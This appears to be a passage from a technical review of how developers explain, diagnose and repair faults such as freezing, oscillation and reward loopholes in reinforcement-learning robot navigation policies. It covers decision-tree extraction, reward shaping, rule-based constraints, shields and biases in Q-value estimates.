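These figures come from a single scenario, and Roth and colleagues deliberately picked an extracted tree that still oscillated a lot. The unfamiliar layout makes the result more convincing than a test on the training map, but one scenario does not show how often the repair would work elsewhere. A developer using this method should look for faulty leaves in one set of scenes and test the edits in another, because the edits might otherwise work only in the layout that revealed the fault.

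The freezing repair was applied to a different tree, which froze in 28% of runs. The program flagged 30 of its 621 nodes, about a tenth of its leaves, and after the edits the tree never froze. That is the only result reported for this tree. The edit replaces stopping with rotating, so a robot that now just turned on the spot might count as no longer frozen. Before accepting the repair, a developer would want to see the success rate and run the loop checks that Amir and colleagues used.

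In the warehouse, the blocking repair changed 381 of 1,559 nodes, giving 151 of them a forward action and 230 a rotation. This is almost half of the tree's leaves, so the result is closer to a new policy than to a correction. Blocking fell from an average of 0.7% to zero, but the average path length grew from 9.45 to 17.3. Roth and colleagues accept the longer paths because people near the robot may prefer safety and comfort to efficiency. But if blocking really was that rare, an 83% longer path is a lot to accept for removing it, and splitting the leaves might have achieved the same with fewer detours.

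In a follow-up study, *MSVIPER*, Roth, Liang and colleagues (2022) tested the approach more widely. They drove a Jackal and a TurtleBot among furniture and moving people, and report that extraction and editing together reduced freezing and oscillation by 90% to 95%. On rough outdoor ground, vibration and oscillation fell by at most 17%. They designed the method for developers who can run a trained policy but cannot retrain it, for instance because the training data no longer exists.

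### Faults that the tree adds and faults that it leaves out

The tree, not the network, caused the crashes in XAI-N. Bastani and colleagues saw a similar fault in a 31-node tree they had extracted, which played a simplified version of Pong perfectly in 50 test games. By verifying the tree, they found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillated and could miss the ball. The original network did not make this mistake, although it may have made others that nobody found.

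They repaired the tree by adding one node at the top, which chose a safer action in the affected region, and then proved in less than five seconds that the new tree never loses. Trees are much quicker to verify than networks, which is a strong reason to put the tree on the robot. It is worth verifying the tree again after every edit, because a high return does not prove safety. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) retrain faulty trees instead of editing them by hand. They found a Cart-Pole tree with a nearly maximal return that they could prove safe for only 27 of 200 steps.

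A tree's form can also introduce faults. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a network balanced a pendulum with smoothly varying forces, but the tree extracted from it had only a few fixed levels of force and switched rapidly between them.

A Q-network already chooses from a fixed set of actions, so replacing it with a tree would not reduce smoothness in this way. However, the tree could still switch back and forth between two actions when a reading hovers around a threshold.

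The reverse error, in which the tree lacks a fault that the network has, is harder to notice. Suppose a network freezes in 1% of situations. A tree that never freezes can still agree with it 99% of the time, and a developer who reads only the tree will conclude that the network never freezes.

With a Q-network, both errors are easy to check. If a leaf tells the robot to stop and this looks wrong, the developer can run the network on the recorded situations that lead to that leaf. If the network also stops, and stopping has a clearly higher Q-value than the other actions, the fault is in the network. If the network drives on, the tree has copied it incorrectly. To find omissions, the developer can measure how often the tree agrees with the network in the recordings where the network misbehaved, instead of averaging over all situations.

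### Agreement and return

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) studies which data a surrogate should learn from. An earlier method, SILVER, fitted its surrogate to a few states selected with Shapley values, and inferred the action for each from that state's position among the others. It was limited to two actions, and the inferred action could differ from the one the network would take. ReShap instead runs the network for 1,000 episodes and records every state it visits and the action it chooses there. It uses Shapley values only to describe the inputs, not to select the data.

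Qian and colleagues fitted three kinds of surrogate to these records: decision trees, linear regression and logistic regression, which gives each action a weighted sum of the inputs and converts the sums into probabilities. They tested them on two Atari games and on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, but not on robots. For a Q-network trained on LunarLander, the results were:

| Surrogate | States in which it chose the network's action | Return, as a share of the network's |
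|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

The decision tree agreed with the network more often than logistic regression did, but its return was less than half the network's. Logistic regression's return was almost twice the network's, which clearly makes it the better replacement. It is doubtful as an explanation, though, because a policy that does so much better than the network has probably left out whatever was lowering the network's return.

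Qian and colleagues treat return as the main measure and agreement with the network as secondary. For a developer looking for the network's faults, agreement matters more, but overall agreement can be misleading. One of the algorithms they tested produced policies that took the same action at every step in both Atari games, so a tree with a single leaf matched them perfectly. If a robot drives straight ahead in 90% of its steps, a tree that always drives straight matches 90% of its actions but explains none of its turns.

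Using every state the network visits gives the surrogate a fuller record of the network's behaviour than using a few selected points. But the record omits states that the surrogate reaches after its own mistakes, which may be one reason the LunarLander tree did so badly.

Collecting data from the tree's own runs, as VIPER does, has a drawback too. Li and colleagues compared the situations that different Pong players got into, using a measure that is zero when two players visit the same situations equally often. VIPER's tree played perfectly, but its distance from the network was 0.3445. Its training data included situations the network would never meet, and these influenced the tree's structure. A version of VIPER that learned only from the network's runs had a distance of 0.0871, about as close as Li and colleagues' own method, but it lost its games with an average score of −7.6. Their method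 also learned only from the network's runs, but it penalised wrong actions according to how bad they were. It stayed close to the network and played about as well as VIPER, which makes it the most attractive of the three for explaining a fault.

### How large a tree can a person read?

A person can always trace one decision through a tree, however large, which gives a local explanation. But *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people cannot work through the computations of a deep tree themselves, so a large tree does not give a global explanation of the policy.

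Many extracted trees are large. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), the trees had about 1,800 branching nodes per agent when limited to 15 levels, and about 4,200 when limited to 20. Smaller trees may match the network less closely. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) extracted a 199-node tree from a PPO network, and the tree chose the same action as the network in 78.3% of test states.

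A decision tree can be useful even when it is too large to read. In XAI-N, a program searched the 1,559 nodes of the warehouse tree for a pattern that a person had defined. This method finds only faults that someone has thought of. If a tree is small enough to read, a person could also find unexpected rules in it, such as a left turn that depends on a distant wall.

More varied training data can make the tree smaller. In the obstacle-avoidance task, Roth and colleagues collected examples from several scenarios of varying difficulty instead of one, and the tree shrank from 2,651 nodes to 411 while its reward rose to the network's level. In a harder task, finding and following a person, the tree still had 1,681 nodes and earned less than half the network's reward.

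Another option is to prune a finished tree. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) started with trees of up to 1,024 leaves, removed the least-visited nodes and ran the policy again after each change, undoing any cut that lowered the reward too much. A Cart-Pole tree kept its performance with only six leaves. In most tasks, though, the reward dropped sharply once pruning passed a certain point. They caution that the number of leaves is only a rough measure of readability, since a larger tree with meaningful inputs can be easier to follow than a smaller one without them.

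Pruning is risky for debugging because it removes rarely visited branches first, and those are where a rare fault appears. If the reward never penalised the fault, removing its branch may not lower the reward. A developer could prune away the branch that makes the robot block people and be left with a tree that no longer describes the network. Published pictures of trees need similar care. Qian and colleagues show their trees cut to three levels, but the agreement and return they report are for the full trees.

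Another approach is to limit the tree's size first, then search for the best tree within that limit. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, did this for 13 small problems, using trees with at most seven branching nodes. In eight of them, the resulting tree performed nearly as well as the best possible policy of any size. In one problem, where a robot crosses a 5 × 5 × 5 grid, a tree with seven branching nodes did as well as a 68-node tree that copied the optimal policy exactly.

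VIPER matched this result on the grid but did much worse at crossing a frozen lake without falling into holes. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is optimal, its tree scored 0.19 and the directly optimised tree scored 0.68. The optimal policy that VIPER imitated often crossed the right-hand side of the lake, so VIPER used some of its few leaves for that area. The small tree was too simple to follow the route and never reached that side, and it had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left.

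Optimising a decision tree directly requires a complete list of states and the probabilities of moving between them, which a robot with a laser scanner does not have. The resulting tree is also not derived from the trained network, so it cannot be used to explain why that network freezes or circles.

Rules from a surrogate can also help developers find faults while the network stays in control. *ORCAID* (2026) extracts rules from a policy, mirrors them, and overrides the policy's decisions with the mirrored versions to look for weaknesses. For a robot that prefers left turns, a rule for passing a box on the left would become a rule for passing it on the right. If the robot then reached its goals sooner, the developer would know in which situations the preference was slowing it down, and could correct the policy there without replacing the rest of it.

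## From diagnosis to repair: changing the reward, the training or the policy

Editing a decision tree or overriding a network's choices changes how one trained robot behaves. If the fault comes from the reward or the training, it can return in the next policy, so a lasting repair has to change the cause. The table matches common causes to repairs, and its last column gives a result the developer should expect if the diagnosis was right.

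| Diagnosed cause | Repair | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The reward makes the fault the best option | Change the term that pays for it | The desired behaviour now has a higher return than the fault |
| The observation lacks information | Add a sensor, a stack of recent scans or memory | The robot acts differently in situations that used to look identical |
| Q-values are wrong in rarely visited situations | Start more training runs in those situations | The Q-values there match the returns of simulated runs |
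| The robot never tried a good action | Explore more, or start some runs partway along the good route | The robot finds the whole route from the usual starting point |
| The policy overfits to its training map | Train on more varied maps | Success rises on maps kept out of training |
| The simulator differs from the real robot | Add the missing inertia, delay or sensor noise | The old policy now shows the fault in the simulator too |

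### Telling a wrong reward from poor exploration

A wrong reward and too little exploration can produce exactly the same behaviour. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) demonstrates this with a teaching tool in which an agent learns to cross a 5 × 5 grid. The goal is eight steps away and gives a reward of 10. A pit four steps away ends the run and normally gives a reward of −10. When Jueng changed the pit's reward to either +5 or +20, the agent learned to enter the pit with all ten random seeds.

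Entering the pit is the best policy under the reward at +20, but not at +5. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a small penalty per step, the route to the pit at +5 is worth about 4.0 and the route to the goal about 6.4. The agent kept falling into the pit before it could discover the goal, so the fault was in its exploration. Jueng had at first mistaken this for a fault in the reward.

Jueng told the two apart by calculating the optimal policy, which is easy with 25 cells but impractical with a laser scanner. A robot's developer can instead script the desired behaviour in the simulator and compare its return with that of the faulty behaviour. If the faulty behaviour gets a higher return than a reasonably good script, the reward is wrong. If the script gets a higher return, the developer should look for the cause in the exploration, the observation or the Q-values.

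### Changing one thing at a time

A repair is also an experiment on the diagnosis, and the following procedure keeps its result readable:

1. Save the faulty policy with its reward, training settings and random seeds.
2. Collect scenes in which the fault occurs and scenes in which the robot behaves well. Set some of each aside for the final test.
3. Write down the suspected cause and the result that would count against it.
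4. Make the one change that this cause calls for, and retrain from several random seeds.
5. Train a control for equally long without the change.
6. Run the old policy, the repaired ones and the control on all the scenes, counting the fault itself as well as collisions, arrivals and travel time.
7. If the fault remains, undo the change before trying another.

The sixth step leaves out the return because a new reward changes the units, so a return of 14 under one reward can't be compared with a return of 50 under another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging the real measures of the task separately from the training reward, because a robot exploiting a loophole earns more reward while doing the task worse. If the network is small enough, verification can also check for loops that the test scenes missed.

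Scenes the robot already handled well matter because a repair can make it fail in them. When Ye and colleagues removed the exploration bonus, their robot stopped going past its goal but began to give up early.

A repair in *ROVER* shows why the control is needed. The researchers wrote three rules for their TurtleBot3 and measured how often its policy satisfied them. They then added a small penalty for abrupt changes in turning, raised the penalty for coming near obstacles, and trained the policy for a few hundred more episodes.

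| Rule | Runs that obeyed it before | Runs that obeyed it after |
|---|---|---|
| End any sharp turn within 50 steps | 9% | 36% |
| Reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% |
| Move away from a nearby obstacle within 50 steps | 45% | 67% |

The original policy had trained for only 500 episodes, and the researchers call it under-trained. On-time arrival improved the most, although neither change to the reward targeted speed, so the extra training probably accounts for some of that gain. A control trained for equally long on the old reward would have shown how much. The researchers chose the new penalties from measurements of the policy's behaviour alone, without explaining the network, which *ROVER* treats as a black box.

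### A reward repair, worked through

Suppose a robot moves one metre per step and its goal is 5 metres away. It earns 1 for each metre of progress, nothing for moving away, and 10 on arrival. The discount factor is 0.99. The trained robot repeatedly moves one metre forward and one metre back until time runs out.

To check whether the reward is responsible, the developer calculates the return of each behaviour. Shuttling earns 1 on every second step:

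1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3

Driving to the goal earns 1 on each of five steps, plus 10 on the fifth:

(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴) + 10 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 4.9 + 9.6 = 14.5

The faulty behaviour receives more than three times as much reward as the desired behaviour, so the network has learned this reward function well, and it is the reward function that should be changed.

One option is to raise the reward for arriving. For a robot one metre from its goal, that reward would have to reach about 49 before arriving was worth more than shuttling. But shuttling would still be worth 50.3, and the repair would fail if someone later raised the discount factor. At 0.999, shuttling would be worth about 500, so the arrival reward would have to be about ten times higher.

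It is better to remove the profit from the loop by charging 1 for each metre of retreat. Shuttling then earns

1 − 0.99 + 0.99² − 0.99³ + … = 1 / (1 + 0.99) ≈ 0.5

while driving to the goal still earns 14.5. The remaining 0.5 comes from discounting, since the robot gains each metre one step before it loses it again. Longer swings earn slightly more. Driving 4 metres forward and 4 metres back, for example, is worth about 2.0, which is still far below 14.5.

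The size of the penalty can affect behaviour that worked before. To get out of a dead end, a robot might have to retreat 3 metres and then advance 8. With a penalty of 1 per metre of retreat, it earns 8 − 3 = 5 before discounting, the same as on a direct route. With a penalty of 2, it earns only 8 − 6 = 2, and in a harder case it might stay in the dead end. The developer should therefore retest the robot in dead ends as well as in the open space where it shuttled.

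### Potential-based shaping

Adding rewards to guide learning, such as those for progress, is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that cannot create a profitable loop. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the robot moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

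F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, almost everything cancels. The robot gains the potential of each state on entering it and loses the same discounted amount on leaving. After T steps, the extra rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, and is exactly zero if the run ends in a state whose potential is zero. The rest depends only on where the robot started, so it cannot favour one behaviour over another.

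For the shuttling robot, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal, so it is −5 at the start and 0 at the goal. A step forward from the start then earns 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04, and the step back earns 0.99 × (−5) + 4 = −0.95. The table compares the returns, and every column includes the arrival reward.

| Behaviour | Arrival reward only | Progress paid, retreat free | Retreat charged at 1 per metre | Potential-based shaping |
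|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the goal | 9.6 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Shuttle forever | 0 | 50.3 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Stand still forever | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

Potential-based shaping adds exactly 5 to every behaviour, so the gaps between them are the same as with the arrival reward alone.

The theorem guarantees that a policy is optimal with the shaping if and only if it is optimal without it. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the condition is also necessary in the sense that any other added reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. The penalty for retreating is still an acceptable repair in this example because the developer could calculate the returns. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies.

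The guarantee also limits what shaping can repair. If the original reward makes it optimal to force people against a wall, that behaviour will still be optimal after any potential-based shaping, so the designer has to correct the original reward first.

Potential-based shaping can help when the robot explores too little. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) proves that a learner with this shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose Q-values start at the potentials. Shaping therefore gives the robot a better first guess about which states are promising. It leaves the optimal policy unchanged but does not guarantee that a neural network will reach it.

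A programming error can break the guarantee. Suppose the designer uses 10 minus the distance to the goal as the potential and forgets to set it to zero after a crash. A robot that crashes on its fourth step, one metre from the goal, then keeps a bonus of 9 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 8.6 that the correct formula would have cancelled.

These methods also require the designer to write the reward as a formula, which is difficult for social norms. *Explanations In, Explanations Out* (Karalus, Halilovic and Lindner) proposes that people tell the robot what it did wrong and why. In its example, a robot plans to drive between a person and the football match they are watching. The person objects that the route crosses their field of vision, so the robot can learn that the problem was not simply being too close. A feature attribution then shows whether the retrained robot is responding to the field of vision. The project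 was at an early stage, but preliminary results suggested that explanations from people speed up training.

### Turning observed faults into training rules

Developers often penalise the symptom directly. In *Broad-persistent Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022), a simulated household robot lost 0.1 points for every turn, partly to stop it from running in circles. The same penalty applies to turns the robot needs, so it must be large enough to discourage circling but small enough to allow necessary turns.

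Finding the right size for a penalty can be difficult. *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained an agent to control how fast a computer sends data, and penalised it whenever it raised the rate several times in a row. Penalties smaller than 2 had no effect, while penalties of 10 or more disrupted the agent's main task.

Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, avoided choosing a fixed penalty. They used PPO to train a TurtleBot3 with the same inputs and three actions as in Amir and colleagues' verification study. Agents that succeeded about 95% of the time still wasted time and energy in three ways, and the researchers wrote a rule against each:

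- After a turn to one side, the robot must not turn to the other side until it has driven forward.
- It must not turn more than 180° in one direction, since a turn the other way would be shorter.
- It must not turn when the goal is straight ahead and the way is clear.

They wrote the rules as small programs that run alongside the training and track the robot's actions. The robot can still take a forbidden action, but doing so adds 1 to that rule's cost. Training then maximises

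expected return − Σ λₖ (expected cost of rule k − permitted cost of rule k)

During training, the program raises each penalty weight λₖ while the robot breaks rule k more often than permitted and lowers it once the robot complies.

The standard form of this method reduced rule violations but left the robot with a low success rate. Corsi and colleagues therefore limited the rules' combined weight to half of the total, so that the reward always counted at least as much as the rules. They also introduced the rules only once the robot had succeeded in more than 60% of its last 100 runs.

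With all three rules, violations almost disappeared, and the success rate settled at about 95%, compared with 87% for ordinary PPO. The researchers then verified 60 networks of each kind, each with a success rate of at least 85%.

| Rule | Violations per run, ordinary PPO | Networks that can break it, ordinary PPO | Networks that can break it, trained with rules | Networks proved to obey it, trained with rules |
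|---|---|---|---|---|
| No turning back and forth | About 13 | 60 of 60 | 22 of 60 | 38 of 60 |
| No turning more than 180° | About 3 | 51 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 41 of 60 |
| No turning when the way is clear | About 17 | 60 of 60 | 9 of 60 | 34 of 60 |

The solver returned no result for the remaining networks within 36 hours. Back-and-forth turning had nearly disappeared from the test runs, but more than a third of the repaired networks could still produce it in at least one situation.

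Corsi and colleagues found the faults by observing the trained agents, without using an explanation method, and could repair them without knowing why the robots oscillated. The rules state what the robot should not do, so they can work for several causes at once, but the cause may remain and produce a different fault that no rule covers. A rule can also forbid something useful, such as turning straight back after turning 30° too far.

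A Q-network could learn from the same rules if the program subtracted the weighted costs from the reward. Because the weights change during training, the replay buffer should store rewards and costs separately and combine them only when computing a target. The network's input should also include the robot's previous action, because whether a right turn breaks the rule against turning back and forth depends on that action.

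### Explanations that become the repair

In some methods, the explanation itself is the change to the policy. Stein (2021), in *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments*, chose a planner suited to this purpose. When the robot reaches the edge of the area it has seen, the planner compares the openings it could explore. A neural network looks at the camera image and estimates three numbers for each opening: the probability that it leads to the goal, the remaining distance if it does, and the distance wasted if it does not. The expected cost of trying an opening first is

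D + P × S + (1 − P) × (E + N)

where D is the distance to the opening, P the probability of success, S the remaining distance, E the wasted distance and N the expected cost of the next-best option.

For example, suppose the robot enters a classroom when it should have followed the corridor. For the classroom, D is 5, P is 0.9, S is 20, E is 10 and N is 40, so the expected cost is 5 + 18 + 5 = 28. The corridor is certain to lead to the goal at a cost of 35. The classroom would cost more than the corridor if P were below 0.67. The robot therefore overestimated the chance that a classroom leads to the goal.

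Stein's program finds such an explanation by adjusting the network's weights step by step until the planner chooses the other opening. It then reports the most important changes in the estimates. The adjusted network already makes the better choice, so accepting the explanation means keeping the new weights.

Stein tested these corrections on the 50 test runs in which the learned planner did worst compared with a simple planner that treats all unseen space as empty. In each, the program corrected one decision and then used the adjusted network for the rest of the run.

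| Planner | Average distance in the 50 runs | Successful corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, uncorrected | 124.2 | – |
| Corrected through the four most important estimates | 93.8 | 37 of 50 |
| Corrected through all estimates | 92.8 | 43 of 50 |
| Simple planner | 85.1 | – |

Here the explanation clearly caused the repair, because both are the same adjustment to the weights. But the experiment does not show that a person could have used the explanation, because nobody had to read it. A program that knew the whole map chose the decision to correct and the right alternative. The corrected planner also remained worse than the simple one in these runs. Each adjustment lasted only until the end of its run, so a developer who wanted to keep one would have to check that it did not make decisions worse elsewhere.

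A developer could adjust a Q-network in the same way until turning right had a higher Q-value than turning left. But the network has no separate estimates of probability and distance, so the adjustment would not produce a readable explanation. It would also change Q-values in other situations.

*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) uses rules both to explain and to repair Q-learning agents. As in *ORCAID*, a program extracts rules from the agent and extends them to similar situations, here using symmetries that the developer supplies. For example, if Pac-Man has learned to go north towards a pellet under certain conditions, going east towards one under the corresponding conditions should also be sensible. The program keeps the extended rules that raise the reward when enforced, and these also show where the agent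 had acted badly.

Enforcing the useful rules raised the reward by as much as 273% without retraining the network, so extra training cannot explain the gain. But the method selects rules by reward, so it cannot repair a wrong reward. For the shuttling robot, it would select rules that made the shuttling more reliable.

### Finding weak points and patching around them

*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) also leaves the original network unchanged. It trains two additional networks to evaluate a finished policy. One estimates the future reward of each action, and the other estimates the risk that the action will lead the robot to violate a safety constraint, for example by hitting a wall. xSRL adds both estimates to a policy graph, so a developer can see where the robot takes risks.

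The developer then tests the risky places by making the robot take harmful actions there in simulation, and compares the graphs with and without this interference to see where the robot fails to recover. The patch is a shield, a program that checks each action before the robot carries it out. If the estimated risk exceeds a threshold, the shield substitutes an action from a separate policy trained for safety.

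In tests on a SAC policy in a simulated navigation task, interfering with half of the risky situations reduced the robot's safety by about 72%. The patched versions of the policy withstood interference better.

The explanation played a mixed role in this repair. The shield needs the risk estimates, but it doesn't require anyone to look at the graph. The graph guided the tests, and testing the same number of randomly chosen situations would show whether it found weak points that chance would have missed. The graph also described the policy imprecisely, predicting the unpatched robot's action 63.4% of the time without interference and the safest patched robot's action only about 34% of the time.

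A developer with a Q-network already has the reward estimates and would need to train only the risk estimates. The risk threshold at which the shield intervenes has to be set carefully, because almost every action in a crowd carries some risk. If the shield intervenes too readily, the robot could freeze instead of colliding.

### Did the explanation help the person who made the repair?

In *Interactive Explanations*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) let people diagnose and repair an agent themselves. The agent had learned to play one level of a Super Mario clone, and they built a new level in which it failed at three points. At one, it kept jumping in circles near a trapped enemy. Thirteen non-experts in reinforcement learning tried to fix the agent.

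A participant could pause the game and ask why the agent had chosen one action or not chosen another. The answer gave the agent's current aim, the features that mattered most and how safe the action was, and contrasted the outcomes of the two actions. The participant then filled in a similar template with the features that should matter, a better action and a goal. The program trained a patch for that goal in 5 to 30 seconds and applied it wherever the chosen features had the same values.

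Twelve of the 13 participants got the agent through the level, and eight made every change they wanted. Fixing the three faults took 25 minutes on average. However, only one participant listed the contrasting outcomes given in answer to a "why did" question among the most useful parts of the system. Most preferred the fields for entering a better action and goal.

The study had no group that used the repair tool without explanations. Participants could see Mario run into an enemy and knew the game well enough to suggest a jump. The explanations may have helped them choose the right features, but the tool might have worked almost as well without the explanations. Navigation faults such as circling a goal would be a harder test, because the better action is less obvious.

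Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also used repairs to investigate the causes. They trained eight new agents with adjusted rewards, taking three to seven hours to train each one. Six no longer had two of the faults but still ran into enemies when there were coins overhead. The other two still had all three faults. The researchers concluded that a wrong reward probably caused the two faults that went away, and that the agent's inaccurate model of the game caused the third. This conclusion is tentative because adjusting the reward fixed nothing in two of the agents.

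Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a benchmark that includes the missing comparison. They plan to put known faults into trained agents and have a language model repair them, either with one explanation method or with none. The language model can run experiments, change the code and retrain the agent in both cases. The score for a repair is

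(performance after repair − performance with the fault) / (performance without the fault − performance with the fault)

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a robot's success rate is 90% without a fault and 40% with it. If a repair made with saliency maps raises it to 80%, the score is 0.8. If a repair made without explanations reaches 75%, the score is 0.7, and the saliency maps get credit only for the difference of 0.1.

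Another control gives the language model a plain description of the fault, to separate how hard the cause is to find from how hard it is to fix. The benchmark has no results yet. Rachum and colleagues predict that for at least one combination of fault and method, the explanation will make the repair worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that is not the cause.

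## How far an explanation of a Q-network can be trusted

An explanation can describe a Q-network correctly and still mislead a developer if the network's Q-values are wrong, in which case the developer should correct the training. An explanation can also misdescribe the network, and the developer should then discard it.

### How the maximum inflates Q-values

Q-learning's target includes the highest Q-value in the next state. Suppose the robot has three actions there, each truly worth 0, and each estimate is off by either +1 or −1, with equal probability and independently of the others. The highest estimate is −1 only if all three errors are negative, which has a probability of 1/8. Otherwise it is +1. The expected maximum is therefore

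7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × (−1) = 0.75

Each estimate is right on average, but the maximum is 0.75 too high. Later updates pass this error back to earlier states, just as they pass back real rewards.

The bias usually grows with the number of actions. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, cite a formula for errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. With m actions, the target is too high by up to

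γε(m − 1)/(m + 1)

If ε is 1 and γ is 0.99, this is about 0.5 for three actions and 0.81 for ten. They also show that the bias can arise whatever the source of the errors, whether noise in the environment or a network that fits the values imperfectly.

If every Q-value were too high by the same amount, the robot would still choose the same actions, and an explanation based on the difference between two actions' Q-values would be unaffected. But an explanation that converts a single Q-value into a probability of success would be too optimistic. In practice the overestimation is uneven, so it can also change which action ranks highest. In some of the Atari games that van Hasselt and colleagues tested, a deep Q-network's scores dropped when the overestimation began.

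### What double Q-learning corrects

Double Q-learning calculates its target from two sets of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂:

target = r + γQ₂(s′, a\*), where a\* is the action with the highest Q₁(s′, a)

In the example with three worthless actions, the action with the highest Q₁ value tends to have a positive error in Q₁. Q₂'s error for that action is independent and averages zero, so the expected score is 0, the correct value.

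The correction can make the estimate too low. Suppose turning left is worth 1 and turning right is worth 0, with the same errors of +1 or −1. Q₁ wrongly ranks right above left a quarter of the time, so the expected score is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75. This is below the true maximum of 1, whereas ordinary Q-learning would estimate 1.25. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, double Q-learning slightly underestimates the maximum.

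Most double Q-networks use the target network as their second set of estimates. The target network is an older copy of the first network, so the two sets are not independent and share many errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that this standard design still overestimated Q-values in 56 of 57 Atari games. Training two sets of estimates in a network with shared layers reduced the overestimation in 42 games, while two separate networks often underestimated. A developer who knows only that a robot learned by double Q-learning therefore cannot tell whether its Q-values are too high or too low.

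The bias in the Q-values is easy to measure, however. Nagarajan and colleagues ran the trained policy, recorded the Q-value of each action it took, and compared each value with the discounted return that followed. A robot's developer can do the same separately for doorways, corridors and open rooms, since errors in opposite directions could cancel out in an overall average. This tests only the actions the robot takes, so to test another action, the developer has to force the robot to take it for one step.

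### Small gaps and sensor noise

The action gap is the difference between the highest and second-highest Q-values. It is often small for a robot that makes frequent decisions, because the Q-value of a wrong action estimates the return if the robot makes that mistake only once and then follows its policy. Suppose a robot earns a reward only for reaching its goal, the discount factor is 0.99, and the best action has a Q-value of 3.00. A wrong turn adds two steps, one to turn away and one to turn back, so its Q-value is 3.00 × 0.99² ≈ 2.94. The gap is only 0.06, even though a robot that kept making the wrong turn would never reach its goal.

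If no Q-value changes by more than e, the preferred action can change only where the gap between the two highest Q-values is at most 2e. Errors of just over 0.03 could therefore reverse the choice in the example. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) uses this limit to analyse a related method.

Sensor noise can have the same effect. Suppose a robot stands still in front of a post, and small random errors in its laser readings slightly change the Q-values:

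| Scan | Q-value for left | Q-value for right | Left minus right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.02 | 2.97 | +0.05 | Left |
| 2 | 2.98 | 3.01 | −0.03 | Right |
| 3 | 3.01 | 2.99 | +0.02 | Left |

A robot may turn left on one scan and right on the next, although nothing in the room has moved. A feature attribution would explain each turn, and both explanations could be faithful to the network. But it is more useful for the developer to know that the two turns have almost equal Q-values and that sensor noise determines which one is chosen. To detect this, the developer can add typical sensor noise to 100 copies of a scan and count how often the action changes.

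*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out that a small gap between the values of two actions makes them easier to confuse but also makes the mistake less harmful. That is true of a single decision, but a robot that keeps switching between the two actions in front of a post may never get past it.

*Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated bicycle that had to reach a goal a kilometre away, choosing an action every hundredth of a second. The researchers stored the action values on a coarse grid instead of in a neural network. With the usual update rule, the early policies circled the goal forever. The researchers changed the rule so that if an action left the bicycle in the same grid cell, the target was computed as if the bicycle would repeat that action. This widened the action gaps without changing which policies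 were optimal, and the bicycle soon learned to reach the goal. The 1998 bicycle had circled its goal because of a badly designed reward, but in this case changing the update rule was enough to stop the circling.

Small gaps between action values also make the network's choice of action depend on when training stops. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that a single update to a deep Q-network changed its preferred action in about 10% of states in Atari games. Late in training, when performance had stopped changing, an update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states. They asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a 10% change would take, and the median answer was 1,000. A learning method that widens the gaps reduced these changes. Before relying on an explanation of one decision, a developer should therefore check whether it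 also holds for other versions of the network saved near the end of training.

### Situations the network rarely saw

A network's Q-values are least reliable where it had little data. Van Hasselt and colleagues illustrate this by fitting curves to the true values of a few states. A more flexible curve matched those values exactly but was less accurate between the states, and the errors were larger where the states were further apart. Training on one batch of states can also unexpectedly change the network's outputs for others, according to *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024). If the robot rarely visits a situation, few later updates will correct such a change.

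Even in a familiar corridor, the network gets much less training data on actions other than the one with the highest Q-value. With five actions and ε at 0.1, the robot takes the highest-valued action 92% of the time and each of the others 2% of the time. As long as the same action stays highest, the robot collects 46 times as much data on it as on any other. An explanation that compares that action with another therefore relies on an estimate that was rarely tested in training.

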